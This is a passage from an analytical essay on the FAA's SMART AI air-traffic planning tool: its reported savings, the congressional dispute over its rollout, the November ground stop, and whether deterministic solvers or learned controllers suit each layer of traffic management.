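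The savings add up to 30 hours of flying and about 14,000 gallons over 50 days, or between three and four flights a day. The reported figures don't cover what planners would have done without the tool or whether the reroutes delayed anyone else, and we would need to know both to judge the savings.

They show even less about safety, because minutes and gallons measure efficiency. Even if all 180 reroutes went smoothly, that is too few to reveal much. If each one had a 1 percent chance of leading to a loss of separation, which would be an appalling rate, there would still be a 16 percent chance of seeing no losses in 180 flights.

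More informative measures would be how often sectors received more traffic than SMART had forecast, how often controllers had to undo a reroute, and how both rates compared with those on similar days without the tool.

ASI has some experience from working with airlines, but on a different task. Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines says in NPR's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that the airline's dispatchers were sceptical at first but changed their minds once they saw results. NPR also reports doubts about whether the technology can scale up to the whole US airspace. These doubts are reasonable, because an airline dispatcher can send one flight through a gap in the weather with little effect on other flights, but a national planner who sends 20 flights through the same gap may fill it.

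### The dispute over the rollout

The FAA originally planned a cautious rollout. It would first use the software in en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September*. Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details* reports that the agency would then expand that use as it validated the process.

In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), a group of lawmakers wrote that they understood the Washington launch would start a 90-day evaluation, with national deployment to follow. Counted from 21 September, that evaluation would end on 20 December. The FAA extended SMART to all 22 en route centres on 10 November, day 50.

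The lawmakers had asked the FAA to pause the tool until it answered their questions. They wanted to know whether anyone had completed and signed a formal safety risk assessment, whether the FAA had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and which AI models SMART uses. They also asked how the tool performs in severe weather, with degraded data and during outages, and what would count as success in the evaluation. Several questions concerned staff, including whether they could override a recommendation after their local managers had accepted it.

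One of the lawmakers' questions was whether the transport department had classed SMART as high-impact AI. A White House budget office memo gives that label to AI in "traffic control systems" and requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and training for operators. The FAA calls SMART a "planning layer" that works alongside its existing systems, so whether the label applies may depend on whether planning counts as traffic control.

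Don Beyer of Virginia, one of the signatories, had said a week earlier that a conversation with Bedford eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). He still signed the letter (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). On 13 October, other House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to examine SMART. They wrote that frontline safety staff had apparently had little or no say in its development and only limited training.

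After the national expansion, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote again on 24 November, criticising the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system". They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed. They also raised reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace. They asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, but no reply appears to have become public by early December.

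The FAA's main defence is that people make the decisions. When CBS News asked Duffy whether AI would replace controllers in managing the airspace, he answered "hell no" (CBS News, *Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*). Bedford argues that better tools will lead to better decisions (The Jerusalem Post, *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*).

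When the FAA awarded the contract, Chris Sununu, who heads the trade group Airlines for America, called the program "an encouraging step forward". By September, airline officials said the tool was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations", according to press reports that the lawmakers cited. These positions are compatible, since an airline can want such a tool and still think the FAA is rushing it.

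The controllers' union opposes automating the separation of aircraft. "Humans will separate airplanes," its president, Nick Daniels, said before the launch. As the FAA describes SMART, the tool leaves separation to controllers.

The FAA's defence doesn't fully answer the lawmakers, who are asking for evidence that the advice is good. Leaving the decision to a human protects against bad advice only if the human can recognise it. A traffic manager can't check 200 data streams by hand, and people tend to trust an aid that is usually right. But the lawmakers have published nothing showing that SMART has given dangerous advice, and their complaint is that they can't tell whether it has.

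### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the national expansion, the FAA stopped departures across the United States. The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, and flights resumed more than four hours later. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers.

Officials blamed the ground stop on a telecommunications failure involving ageing equipment, according to Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Controllers described losing radio frequencies and the automation that hands aircraft from one controller to the next, according to *FAA Outage* (2026), a live tracker from the newsletter America 2.0.

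The argument that SMART caused the outage is based on timing. The FAA, the transport department and ASI all denied a connection, and the homeland security secretary said there was no sign of one. The FAA and ASI have an obvious interest in denying it, but the FAA also gave a technical reason, which is that SMART doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. A planning tool separated from that system by two groups of people is unlikely to have caused the loss of radio frequencies, so the outage is not evidence against AI in air traffic control.

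### Who proposes to automate separation

SMART may be the most advanced planning tool of its kind. Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told the Associated Press that no other country uses a similar AI tool, though Eurocontrol is testing one.

Most of the serious work on automating separation itself comes from research programmes, many of them European. They include Eurocontrol's ARGOS, Project Bluebird in Britain, the Swedish planner from IBM and LFV, and NASA's AutoResolver. All four rely mainly on written rules or explicit search, although Bluebird may add learned controllers later. EASA's draft guidance on automation with no human user present covers aviation in general and is not a plan to remove controllers.

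Drones and air taxis are treated differently because planners expect more of them than controllers could handle by radio. European rules for drone traffic, known as U-space, have applied since January 2023. In airspace covered by these rules, an operator submits each flight plan to a service provider, which approves it only if it doesn't overlap in space and time with a flight already approved. The provider handles requests of equal priority in the order they arrive. The FAA's 2020 concept for air taxis described corridors in which controllers would not separate aircraft.

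The U-space check is simple enough to write as a deterministic program. It can't keep drones apart if one strays from its plan, so drones also need a way to adjust in flight. Researchers have trained machine-learning controllers to do this, such as Aziz and Wei's, so far in simulation.

### The argument, layer by layer

How much the argument matters in each layer depends on what a wrong output costs and whether anyone has time to catch it.

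| Layer | Likely result of a wrong output | Time to catch it | A situation designers might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic flow management | Delays, wasted fuel, an overloaded sector | Hours or days | Every departure in the country stops, then restarts |
| Separating airliners | Loss of separation | Minutes | Several aircraft lose radio contact while avoiding a storm |
| Separating drones and air taxis | Collision, with people below or on board | Seconds to minutes, perhaps with no controller watching | Satellite positions become wrong across a whole city |
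| Collision avoidance | Collision | Seconds | A new type of aircraft that climbs unlike any in the model |

The examples in the last column are only illustrations, since a designer who has read them can plan for them.

### Traffic flow management

A planning tool might have to decide whether to reroute flights before a possible storm. Suppose 12 aircraft are due to cross a sector in the same 15 minutes, and the sector can handle 12 in good weather but only 8 in a storm. Rerouting four flights in advance delays each by 10 minutes, or 40 minutes in total. If planners do nothing and the storm comes, four aircraft will have to circle or turn away at the last moment, which delays each by 30 minutes, or 120 minutes in total.

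If p is the probability of the storm, rerouting is worthwhile when

120p > 40, or p > 1/3

A solver can make this comparison perfectly and give the same answer every time. But it needs a forecast of p, and a better solver can't correct a wrong forecast. If the true probability is 50 percent but the forecast is 25 percent, the solver will recommend doing nothing, which loses an expected 60 minutes instead of 40.

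This is a problem for steps 3 and 5 of the argument. Engineers can write down the rules of separation, but they have to use records of past traffic and weather to estimate things like how many flights will leave Chicago late on a snowy Friday, whether they do it with a neural network or a table of averages. A solver used for flow management therefore depends on historical data too, so choosing it over a learned program doesn't avoid the weakness described in step 3.

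Step 1 is easier to satisfy here. Planners have time to wait for a slow answer, and a frozen forecaster combined with a repeatable solver would be deterministic in the textbook sense. If an airline asked why its flight was given a longer route, the FAA could replay the decision, provided it had stored the inputs and the exact software version.

The ground stop illustrates why step 2 is harder. When departures resumed that Friday night, aircraft and crews were in the wrong cities, and the published schedules no longer described what airlines would do. A forecasting model trained on ordinary evenings would probably have done badly. One that relied more on live positions and newly filed flight plans might have recovered sooner. The public accounts don't cover how SMART performed.

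However, when something new happens in this layer, people can cut the number of flights or stop departures altogether, as the FAA did on 13 November. This is expensive, but it doesn't require the program to interpret the situation, and it works for a wide range of causes, including ones nobody has identified yet.

The argument is therefore weakest against SMART as the FAA describes it. For a bad recommendation to kill anyone, several groups of people would have to accept it, a sector would have to become overloaded, a controller would have to miss a conflict, and collision avoidance would have to fail. These events are not independent, though, because an overloaded controller is more likely to miss a conflict. At Überlingen, for example, one controller was covering two workstations.

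Two changes could make SMART more safety-critical without giving it any more authority. One is the loss of margin. The rectangular blocks around storms waste airspace, but they leave room for forecast errors. Suppose a gap between two storms is 20 miles wide and each storm drifts towards the other at 10 knots, so the gap will close in an hour. If SMART sends a stream of aircraft towards it 90 minutes ahead because it underestimates the drift, controllers will have to turn them all away at about the same time. Planners could keep some of the margin by using only gaps that would stay open even if the forecast were somewhat wrong.

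The other is dependence. The FAA hopes SMART will create capacity for new airlines, cargo operators and air taxis. If airlines fill that capacity, people won't be able to manage the schedules without the tool. An outage will then be much more serious than it would be today, which will make the lawmakers' question about backups more important.

### Separating airliners

Duffy has described SMART as doing something closer to separation. According to AeroXplorer, he said a controller would get a notice to change one aircraft's path slightly, resolving a conflict one and a half to two hours ahead. If "conflict" means a predicted loss of separation between two particular aircraft, the arithmetic makes this implausible.

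In the worked example, two aircraft cross at right angles at 480 knots, and they lose separation if their distances from the crossing differ by less than 7.07 miles. A speed error of 10 knots adds up to 15 miles in 90 minutes. Suppose the error in each aircraft's predicted position follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 miles. Even if both are predicted to reach the crossing at the same moment, the chance that they will lose separation is only about 26 percent.

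Delaying one of them by 53 seconds would move it back 7.07 miles, exactly enough to separate them if the predictions were perfect. With these errors, the delay would reduce the risk only from 26 percent to 25 percent. The aircraft would need a much larger change, or would have to keep correcting their speed to hold a planned time, which would stop the error from growing.

SMART's warnings are therefore more likely to be useful for crowding than for pairs of aircraft. Bedford seems to use "conflict" to mean crowding, since he speaks of "scheduling conflicts" that become delays. The distinction matters because a program that resolves conflicts between aircraft has to be right about each pair, while one that relieves crowding gives advice about averages.

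The argument would apply much more strongly to automation that itself separated aircraft. A wrong instruction could lead to a loss of separation within minutes, and a controller who was only supervising might well miss the error. Stopping departures wouldn't help the aircraft already in the sector. Step 1 would be a reasonable demand in most of its senses, because controllers have to plan around the program and investigators have to reconstruct what it did.

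An explicit model is also more practical here than in flow management, because the rules of separation are written down and a short program can check a plan against them. Data still matter for predicting winds and climb rates, but a buffer can make up for some of the prediction error. This supports part of step 5. It doesn't fix the problem with step 4, since aircraft lost separation in the Swedish planner's simulations partly because some climbed more slowly than its model assumed.

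The argument also leaves out the option that the FAA and the union have chosen, which is to keep human controllers in charge of separating airliners. Neither proposes to give that job to a learned controller, so rejecting learned controllers wouldn't change how the job is done now, but handing it to a solver would. A supporter of step 5 would have to show that the solver does better than today's controllers, who already have conflict probes to help them.

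### Separating drones and air taxis

Human controllers may not be able to manage drones and air taxis, so the choice there is more likely to be between a solver and a learned controller. The evidence on which is better is also most evenly balanced for these aircraft. In the Delft experiments, a simple formula did better than learned controllers in one study and worse in another.

The harm from an error varies widely between aircraft. A small delivery drone that gets lost over farmland can often land, and the operator loses a parcel. An air taxi carries passengers, flies over people, and can hover only until its battery runs out. It would be odd to apply the same standard to both just because the same kind of software could fly them.

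Novel situations may be more dangerous in drone traffic because they can affect every aircraft at once. If satellite positions become unreliable across a city, every drone's program and any monitor that uses the same positions will receive bad data at the same time. Waymo's cars had a similar problem in the San Francisco blackout, when their requests for help overwhelmed the remote workers. A program's ability to handle one faulty drone is weak evidence of how a thousand will behave together, whether the program uses machine learning or a deterministic solver.

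### Collision avoidance

Predictable behaviour matters most in the last seconds before a collision, when nobody has time to review an instruction. The argument would also make the least difference there, because neither TCAS II nor the approved design of ACAS Xa relies on a learned controller.

The record in this layer supports step 1 better than step 4. Because TCAS behaves the same way every time, pilots can train for its instructions and engineers can replay an encounter. But the same rules failed at Überlingen, where one crew disobeyed an instruction and nobody had time to correct the failure. A deterministic program can be the right choice here, but its designers still need to keep looking for encounters that its model leaves out.
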